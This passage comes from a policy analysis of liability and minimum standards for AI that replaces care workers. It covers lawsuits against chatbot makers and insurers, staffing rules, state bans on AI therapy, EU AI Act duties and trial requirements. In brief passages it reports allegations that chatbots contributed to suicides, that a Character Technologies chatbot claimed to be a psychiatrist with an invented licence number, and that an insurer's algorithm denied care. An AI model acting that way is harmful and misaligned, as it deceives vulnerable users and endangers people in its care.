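Private equity buyouts raised deaths among nursing home patients by about 11%. Of every 111 patients who died after a buyout, roughly 100 would have died anyway, so the chance that the buyout caused a particular death is about 10%. Without further evidence of what caused each death, the families of all the estimated 22,500 extra dead could lose their lawsuits.

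Evidence about the individual can fill this gap. A transcript might show that software ignored a clear statement of suicidal intent, and a court would give that far more weight than an average. Software may leave better evidence than an unrecorded telephone call. But the family would still have to prove that a competent reply would probably have saved the caller. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had taken charge of a patient.

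Some American states let claimants recover for a lost chance of survival, mostly in medical cases. Suppose a competent counsellor would have had a 40% chance of saving a caller and the software had a 10% chance. Under the ordinary rule, the family gets nothing, because the caller would probably have died even with the counsellor. The family could get 30% of the damages under the lost-chance rule, or $300,000 of a $1 million loss.

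### Lawsuits over consumer chatbots

Most of the recent litigation concerns chatbots that people chose for themselves. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

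The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) describes the legal question as whether chatbots are more like books, which consumer protection laws generally don't cover, or blenders, which manufacturers have to make safe. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". The families suing say that specific design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, are product defects.

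The most important ruling so far came in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over another teenager's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design features, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The ruling is therefore a useful precedent for plaintiffs facing a motion to dismiss, but not for proving that a chatbot was defective or caused a death.

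Courts have split on the same question in cases against social media companies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California trial in which the court decided that social media platforms were not products, but the plaintiffs still won on negligence. A claim can still succeed after such a ruling, but the claimant then has to prove carelessness.

Proving a design defect often involves showing that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review points out that this may be difficult for language models, because no programmer wrote the instruction that produced a particular reply. But experts could give the same conversation to other models available at the time. If most of those models detected the danger and responded well, that would be decent evidence that a safer design existed.

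Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A state suing over deceptive claims typically doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The same approach might work against a care provider that claimed in its advertising that an AI counsellor was as safe as a human one. However, any penalties may go to the state rather than the people harmed.

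These cases are only a partial guide to AI that a care provider deploys. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help a crisis line's client sue the vendor, but the claim against the crisis line would still depend on negligence. Foreseeability also differs, because a crisis line could hardly argue that it did not expect suicidal callers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

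### Lawsuits over AI in care

The Zoroya suit against the 988 line may not involve AI, but another helpline suit does concern AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *Genesys Hit With Lawsuit for Recording Abuse Hotline Calls* (2025) reports that three people who had used the National Domestic Violence Hotline sued Genesys, a vendor, for allegedly recording and analysing conversations without consent. Their complaint concerns privacy rather than the quality of the help.

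A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth more directly concerns the replacement of people's judgement. The plaintiffs were in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare funding. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict instead of doctors to deny payment for care in skilled nursing facilities, and that some patients got worse or died as a result. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

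Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused the plaintiffs from going through the government's appeals process first, because doing so would have been futile. Federal Medicare law overrode most of their state-law claims, but they could still claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Humana, another insurer, also argued that Medicare law blocked the claims against it, according to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025).

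This protection is narrow. The patients can sue because UnitedHealth promised them human judgement, so an insurer that stopped making the promise might avoid such claims altogether. The remedy could also be small compared with the harm. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages, which is how much the patients overpaid for their insurance.

The case may still reveal how the insurer made its decision. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its projected savings on this kind of care, the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommended it, and whether nH Predict was meant to replace doctors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once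 it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the program. The internal documents could help explain the rise, which doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. The plaintiffs sued in 2023, and the court was still resetting deadlines for class certification in May 2026.

### Immunity, waivers and indemnity

Even when the facts are clear, who pays depends on several legal rules. People can usually sue a government only where it has agreed by law to be sued. Legislatures often cap awards and keep the government immune from lawsuits over policy choices, which might include a decision to buy software. If a state caps awards at $300,000 and a client suffers a $1 million loss, the client bears the other $700,000.

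Providers can ask clients to sign a waiver, agreeing in advance not to sue. Courts are often reluctant to enforce waivers for essential services. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. Under an arbitration clause, the client can still bring a claim, but a private arbitrator decides it instead of a jury. The process is often confidential, and many clauses rule out class actions, which clients need when each one's loss is too small to justify a separate claim.

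An indemnity clause determines which organization pays when a client sues. If a vendor indemnifies a crisis line, the vendor covers the line's losses, so the vendor has more reason to make its system safe and the line has less reason to check it. A vendor's contract may instead cap its liability at one year's fees. For the tool that costs $9,000 a year, a $500,000 award would then leave the crisis line to pay $491,000. A small charity might not have that much money, and the client would bear whatever loss it couldn't pay.

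### Would liability change the decision?

Liability affects the adoption condition by raising θ, the institution's share of the loss. In the crisis line example, suppose one contact in 1,000 does $40,000 of harm and the rest do none, so the average loss is still $40 a contact. Half of those who sue win full damages, and each suit costs the line $10,000 in legal fees. As before, checking costs $9 a contact and prevents three quarters of the harm.

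| Badly harmed clients who sue | Cost of AI without checking | Cost of AI with checking | Cost of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.00 | $12.00 | $25.00 |
| 1 in 10 | $12.00 | $12.75 | $25.00 |
| 1 in 5 | $15.00 | $13.50 | $25.00 |
| All | $39.00 | $19.50 | $25.00 |

Checking the AI becomes cheaper for the line than leaving it unchecked once about 13% of badly harmed clients sue. Even if all of them sued, the line would not bring back the staff. With these figures, that is the right result, because checked AI is also the cheapest option for society. If checking caught few of the dangerous mistakes, keeping the AI would be the wrong result.

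Probably fewer than 13% would sue. Crisis callers are often anonymous, their families may never learn that they called, and nursing homes left 43% of serious falls out of their official reports. Liability also doesn't deter small losses. If the $40 loss were spread evenly over every caller, nobody would sue, and the crisis line would keep using unchecked AI.

Insurance could weaken or strengthen the line's incentive to check. If one in ten badly harmed clients sued, the line's expected legal costs would be $27,000 a year without checking and $6,750 with it. If an insurer charges the same premium either way, the line gains nothing from avoiding lawsuits. If the insurer instead lowered the premium by the full difference when the line checked, the line would save $20,250 a year, or $2.25 a contact. Checking already saves the line $6 a contact, so the total saving would be $8.25, still less than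 the $9 that checking costs. An insurer could do more by refusing to cover unchecked systems, if the line could not operate without insurance.

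## Which minimum standards are proposed, and would they work?

A **minimum standard** is a legal or contractual lower limit on staffing, outcomes or access to a person. It applies to every client before any harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward, and few harmed clients bring one. American and European lawmakers have passed several minimum standards that affect AI in care, but the United States has since repealed its staffing rule for nursing homes, and the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI.

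### When a minimum standard helps

The economist Leland analysed minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). When buyers cannot judge quality, good and bad sellers get the same price, and the best sellers may leave because it does not cover their costs. Suppose three providers can each serve one client:

| Provider | Cost of the care | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $8 | $10 |
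| Better | $18 | $30 |
| Best | $32 | $50 |

Clients cannot tell the providers apart, so they will pay only the average value of the care on offer. With all three in business, the average is $30, which is less than the best provider's cost, so that provider closes. The average then falls to $20, which is enough to keep the other two open. Society gains $2 from the basic provider and $12 from the better one, or $14 in total.

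A standard that bars the basic provider raises the average value to $40. The best provider can reopen, and society's gain rises to $30. If the standard is so strict that only the best provider passes, the gain drops to $18 and only one client gets care. Leland concludes that a profession that writes its own standard is likely to set it too high. The economist Shapiro finds that even a good standard generally excludes things that some buyers want. Here it excludes basic care that cost $8 and was worth $10.

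In care, the payer often fixes the price, which changes the result. If a government pays $20 regardless of quality, banning the basic provider does not bring back the best one, because its care costs $32. One client loses care, and society's gain falls from $14 to $12. So a payer that raises the standard usually has to raise the price too.

The argument also assumes that better care costs more. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, shows that some of Leland's conclusions no longer hold if suppliers' costs fall as quality rises. AI might eventually make better care cost less to provide. If an AI service cost $5 and was worth $45 to clients, a rule requiring human staff would exclude it, but a rule requiring good outcomes would allow it.

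According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than a compulsory minimum. With certification, buyers learn which sellers are good and can still choose any of them. That could help a daughter who has a month to compare care homes, but not someone who is suicidal and needs help tonight.

### A minimum number of staff hours

The CMS (2024) staffing rule for American nursing homes required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Any nursing staff could provide the other 0.48 hours. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of care a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts.

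A registered nurse also had to be in the building at all times. This mattered most to small homes. For a home with 25 residents, the ratio required fewer than 14 hours of registered nursing a day, but round-the-clock cover required 24.

ASPE's *Nurse Staffing Estimates in US Nursing Homes, May 2024* (2024), from the health department's policy office, found that 59% of homes already met the rule's minimum for total nurse staffing and 50% met its minimum for registered nurses. Far fewer met every part of the rule, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Finalized Nursing Staff Standards Will Impact Most LTCFs* says that about 80% would have had to add staff.

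No nursing home ever had to meet the federal staffing minimums. Two federal district courts struck them down in 2025, and in July of that year Congress suspended them until the end of September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed them in December and restored the old requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. Federal rules now require 8 hours of registered nursing a day in a home with 100 residents, instead of the 55 the minimums would have required. The home must still have "sufficient" staff, and many states set their own minimums.

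CMS said it repealed the rule partly because nurses are scarce, especially in rural and tribal areas, where homes said the rule might force them to close. The rule also didn't account for how ill residents were, and CMS no longer thought it was the best reading of the law. According to HHS, the health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that "rigid, one-size-fits-all mandates fail patients". CMS estimated that the repeal would save homes, patients and payers $55.1 billion over ten years and cost Medicare $3.3 billion.

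Opponents of the repeal say it will lead to deaths. A team led by Rachel Werner, a physician and health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that the rule could save about 13,000 lives a year, according to the university's health policy institute, Penn LDI. The rule would cost $5.5 billion a year, or about $424,000 per life saved. American agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million, and by that measure the benefits would far exceed the cost. But an earlier version of the Danish study of nurses on leave valued a year of life at age 85 at $62,000. At that value, each resident saved would have to live almost seven more years for the benefits to match the cost. Many would not live that long, although this calculation leaves out the injuries and infections that the rule might also have prevented.

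#### What earlier minimums did

Werner and colleagues (2026), in *State Nursing Home Minimum Staff Mandates*, tested the claim that staffing rules cause nursing homes to close. They followed nearly 6,900 homes over 14 years in 22 states, half of which had no mandate. Mandates raised staffing without causing closures. A home's labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year under a mandate, but its net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

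Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. It may have come from states raising their Medicaid rates at the same time. If so, the study is good evidence that homes survive a mandate when Medicaid helps pay for it, but weaker evidence that they would survive an unfunded one. Most state minimums were also lower than the federal rule. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, counted only six states that required 3.5 hours or more and 15 that had no hourly minimum.

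Nursing homes sometimes meet a minimum in the cheapest way. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied California and Ohio, where total nursing hours rose by 5%. The rules counted nurses' and aides' hours equally, so homes shifted towards aides. They also cut support staff, whom the rules did not count. Inspectors still found fewer severe problems, so residents seem to have benefited overall.

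California raised its minimum staffing level for nursing homes in 2018 and added a separate minimum for aides. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California's homes with those in neighbouring states. Total staffing rose by 4.8%, but a year later about 30% of homes still fell short of the minimum for aides. Only 3 of 13 quality measures improved, two of them at the 10% significance level, which about one measure in ten would reach by chance alone. A small increase in hours may do too little to show up in these measures.

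#### Could software count as hours?

The 2024 rule would not have allowed a home to count software toward its staffing hours. The NRHA (2024), a rural health care association that opposed the rule, explains that a home had to divide the hours its staff worked by its number of residents. Aides had to be people, and McDermott Will & Emery notes that even paid feeding assistants did not count.

But a legislature can widen the list of workers who count toward the minimum, which can change the care residents get even if the total hours stay the same. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) describes how Florida did this in 2022. The state kept its total at 3.6 hours per resident but cut the minimum for nursing assistants from 2.5 to 2, and let other workers, such as feeding assistants, fill 0.6 hours. Between April 2021 and October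 2022, nursing assistants' time fell from 2.55 to 2.33 hours per resident, and more residents went to hospital. The law may not have caused these changes, because the study had no comparison state and the pandemic also affected staffing and hospital use.

AI could be added to such a list next. *Optimizing Long-Term Facility Staffing With Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in a journal for long-term care doctors, already presents AI as a flexible answer to fixed staffing requirements. If a state counted sensors as 0.2 hours of daily care per resident, a home with 100 residents could cut 20 hours of aides' time a day, worth about $127,000 a year at the median care wage. If the sensors saved only 10 hours of work a day, the home would still comply, but its residents would lose a total of 10 hours of care a day.

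A better rule would credit software only with the time an independent study shows it saves, minus the time staff spend on alarms and repairs. Even then, a minimum for staff hours does little to protect jobs in homes that are well above it, as the Japanese nursing homes were.

### Limits on what AI may do

Other laws reserve certain work for people. Quartz (2026) describes Illinois's ban on AI therapy as the strictest in the country. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need written consent if AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions, write treatment plans without a professional's approval, or detect emotions. The state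 can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

It is unclear whether the Act covers crisis lines. It defines therapy broadly, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, which could include answering a crisis call. But that reading would also forbid unlicensed human volunteers from answering crisis calls, so regulators will probably avoid it. An AI that replaced the volunteers might then be legal too. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A company could try to use the self-help exemption by describing a chatbot like Tessa as educational material.

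The ban on detecting emotions may do some harm. It might prohibit a licensed counsellor's clinic from using software to pick out suicidal messages so that a person can answer them first.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids public schools to use AI for the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. It also bars licensed providers from using AI in direct care, and companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care. A company can be fined up to $15,000 per violation, and a licensed provider can face discipline.

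The words "specifically programmed" leave a large gap in the law. Nevada residents can still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot, but a company cannot offer them one that clinicians designed and tested for the purpose. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could deny people safe and effective treatment. This objection is strongest where no therapist is available.

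Neither state requires anyone to employ a counsellor. A Nevada school may not replace its social worker with AI, but the law does not stop it from abolishing the post and leaving pupils with no service, as NEDA did with its callers. The ban does remove one motive for the cut, since the school can no longer present a chatbot as the replacement.

How regulators count violations also matters more than the size of the fine. In the earlier example, a crisis line that handles 9,000 contacts a year saves $216,000 a year by using AI. A $10,000 fine is less than three weeks' savings if regulators count the whole service as one violation, but if they count every contact, almost no provider could afford to break the law.

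#### The states that followed

Five more states passed laws in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont restrict AI therapy, while Tennessee forbids AI systems to present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's review, shows how the details differ. Colorado bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy by AI. This could work better than a fine because it removes the income that makes replacement profitable. Vermont exempts research overseen by an ethics board, so researchers there can test whether AI therapy works. Illinois has no such exemption, so its ban may prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it.

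Lawmakers may also want to protect therapists' interests. Illinois said its law would protect patients while "protecting the jobs" of behavioural health providers, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). Leland's warning about professions that set their own standards applies here, although the legislature wrote this standard. A wish to protect jobs is a good reason to ask for evidence that the rule also protects patients, though it does not make the rule wrong.

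#### Professional titles

Some states restrict only what an AI may call itself. Oregon's House Bill 2748 (2025) reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for humans. California's Assembly Bill 489 (2025) bans AI products from using words that imply a health care licence, and lets the licensing boards enforce the ban. Both took effect in January 2026. These laws prevent a real deception and barely reduce clients' access to services. They don't stop AI from replacing care workers, because a company can rename its "AI nurse" a "care guide" and sell it to the same hospital.

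Licensing law can also make cases easier to win. Manatt Health describes a lawsuit in which Pennsylvania accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine without a licence, because one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and invented a licence number. The state does not have to prove that the chatbot injured anyone.

#### Federal moves to override state law

All of these state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Therapy laws mostly concern how people use AI, so many would probably survive the bill. Nevada's ban on offering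 specially programmed systems comes closer to regulating development.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for AI companies. State bans on AI therapy might or might not survive, depending on the final wording. States have a fairly strong argument for keeping them, because they have long decided who may practise a health profession.

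### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act allows AI to do care work but attaches duties to its use in sensitive areas. Systems that decide whether someone qualifies for public benefits or services, including health care, count as high-risk. So do systems that classify emergency calls or rank emergency patients by urgency. An algorithm like the one in Arkansas would almost certainly be covered, and software that ranks callers to a suicide line might be. AI that only tidies up a social worker's notes would probably be exempt, because the Act excludes narrow tasks that do not affect the decision. A care robot can also count as high-risk if it is a medical device or machine that already needs an outside safety assessment.

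The company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess its effect on people's rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them.

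These duties would have helped in several earlier cases. Arkansas's software left out diabetes problems, and the state might have found the error before it reduced anyone's care. But the Act does not require a system to be as good as the staff it replaces, and an agency could meet every duty and still cut their jobs. An overseer also does little good if a formula is accurate but allots too few hours.

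The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An EU amendment has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Agencies therefore have more than a year to buy and install systems before the duties apply.

### A right to reach a person

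Some rules let the client, rather than the provider, choose whether a human is involved. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, but under some of them the person can still demand that a human look at the case. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't avoid the law just by having an official approve every result.

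In the United States, the White House's nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems and reach a human where appropriate. Several states have since adopted a narrower version for insurance. Manatt Health lists Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota as having passed laws in 2026 against using AI to deny coverage without human review.

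For a crisis line, the right would have to mean that a caller who asks for a person can talk to one quickly, not just that a person reviews a decision. That depends on how many staff remain. Suppose a line receives 60 calls an hour, each lasting 20 minutes, and 40% of callers ask for a person. Those 24 calls would keep eight counsellors fully occupied. If the line has kept four, half the callers who ask for a person will not reach one.

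A maximum waiting time would make the right to speak to a person harder to evade. The provider could still hide the option deep in a menu, so an inspector would have to call to check. The right also helps only people who know they need a person and are able to ask. Someone with dementia may be unable to ask, and a suicidal caller may be too ashamed. A crisis line should also have to pass callers to a person when it detects danger, whether or not they ask.

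### Testing before cutting posts

A government could require providers to pass a non-inferiority trial before they cut any care jobs. No American state appears to require this. Regulators already ask for comparable evidence about many medicines, whose quality patients also cannot judge.

The margin is how much worse the new service is allowed to be. A smaller margin permits less harm but requires a larger trial. Suppose counsellors help 60% of callers and the AI does just as well. A trial would then need about 4,200 callers in each group to rule out a loss of three percentage points. An average 988 centre handles 37,000 contacts a year, so it could finish in under three months. But a loss of three points would mean that the centre helped about 1,100 fewer people each year. Ruling out a loss of one point would take about 38,000 callers in each group, or two years. Even that trial would be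 too small to detect a rise in deaths.

Running a separate trial at every centre would be wasteful. A national funder could test one system across many centres and let the others adopt it on the same terms. The approval would have to cover only the version tested, as Tessa's upgrade showed. Vendors now replace their models every few months, so the funder might require a new trial only for large updates and repeat a standard set of conversations for small ones.

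A provider could also make the trial easier to pass by letting its human service decline first. If a helpline cuts staff until its counsellors answer 50% of calls instead of 90%, an AI can match it much more easily. The trial should therefore compare the AI with the human service at its best level in recent years, or with a national standard.

The closest proposals to a minimum standard would license AI rather than compare its performance with that of staff. Manatt Health describes bills in Idaho and Iowa that would give an AI service a two-year provisional licence while the state checked its safety. The bills are based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, and neither was expected to pass in 2026. Utah has already relaxed its rules for two AI companies, one in prescription renewal and one in psychiatry. The state's medical licensing board has called for the immediate suspension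 of the prescription pilot and said that nobody consulted it before the launch.

### Contracts, published results and savings

Public payers can set standards without a new law by writing them into contracts. The GovAI Coalition already asks vendors about performance in its AI FactSheet, though many vendors leave out the numbers. European procurement specialists have drafted model clauses for buying AI, which public bodies can choose to use. For a crisis line, the most useful clauses would forbid the vendor from changing the system without approval, give independent auditors every conversation, and require enough human staff to take over if the system fails.

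The requirement for human staff, often called a fallback clause, is the most expensive of the proposed standards. If the line with 9,000 contacts a year had counsellors handle a fifth of them, its costs would rise from $9,000 with AI alone to $52,200, but it would still save $172,800 compared with using only staff. The requirement also keeps people who can do the work and check the AI's. Without them, suspending a bad system may leave clients waiting, as it did in Arkansas.

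Contract clauses work only if the buyer is willing to enforce them. A small council with no one to read an audit may gain little from the right to demand one, so several councils could share an auditor. Clauses also don't cover purchases too small to need a formal contract.

Publishing outcomes could put pressure on providers whose contracts are weak. This can fail when providers report their own results, as the American nursing home website shows, so a regulator should calculate the figures from hospital and death records. The regulator should also publish what providers spend on staff. The part of the 2024 rule that requires states to report what share of Medicaid money goes to care workers survived the repeal, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). The public will at least be able to see whether that share falls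 after homes buy AI.

A payer can also control how a provider uses its savings. Parker proposes a modest version, in which councils set aside time for checking AI notes. Some American states have wage pass-through laws, which direct extra Medicaid money to care workers' pay. Providers can get around such rules by moving money between budgets. A charity told to spend $100,000 of its savings on supervisors can do so and cut the same amount from its existing supervision budget. To prevent this, the rule has to set a total for supervision spending.

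### How the designs compare

The table covers each design on its own. "Access" means the care that clients might lose because of the rule.

| Design | What the regulator measures | How a provider can evade it | Cost in access | Forms of substitution it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing minimum | Hours worked per resident | Use cheaper staff; lobby to count software | High if the payer does not fund it | Full replacement and staff reduction |
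| Ban on AI therapy | Who or what treats the client | Call the service self-help or education | High where no therapist is available | Full replacement, gap filling and some automated first contact |
| Limit on titles | Words the AI uses | Choose another name | Very low | None directly |
| EU high-risk duties | Documents, testing and oversight | Claim that the AI only assists | Low to moderate, through higher costs | Automated first contact and automated decisions |
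| Right to a person | Time taken to reach someone | Hide the option or keep too few staff | Low if the payer funds the staff | Full replacement and automated first contact |
| Trial before cuts | Difference in clients' outcomes | Run down the human service first | Moderate, through delay | Full replacement and staff reduction |
| Published outcomes | Falls, deaths and other results | Underreport, or avoid high-risk clients | Low, unless providers turn people away | All four, but only after harm |
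| Contract clauses | Logs, software versions and fallback staff | Buy outside the formal process | Low to moderate | All four, where a public body pays |
| Rules on savings | Spending on staff and checking | Move money between budgets | Low | Staff reduction |

Gap filling is the hardest form to regulate well. A strict rule would deny AI to people who have nothing else, while an exemption would let a provider begin by filling a gap and cut its staff later. American education law has long dealt with a similar problem by requiring schools to use certain federal grants to "supplement, not supplant" their other funding. A funder could likewise let a crisis line use AI without a full trial for calls its counsellors cannot answer, as long as the line's budget for counsellors does not fall. The condition should apply to the budget rather than the number of counsellors employed, because otherwise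 a line that could not fill a vacancy would have to switch off the AI when its callers most needed it.
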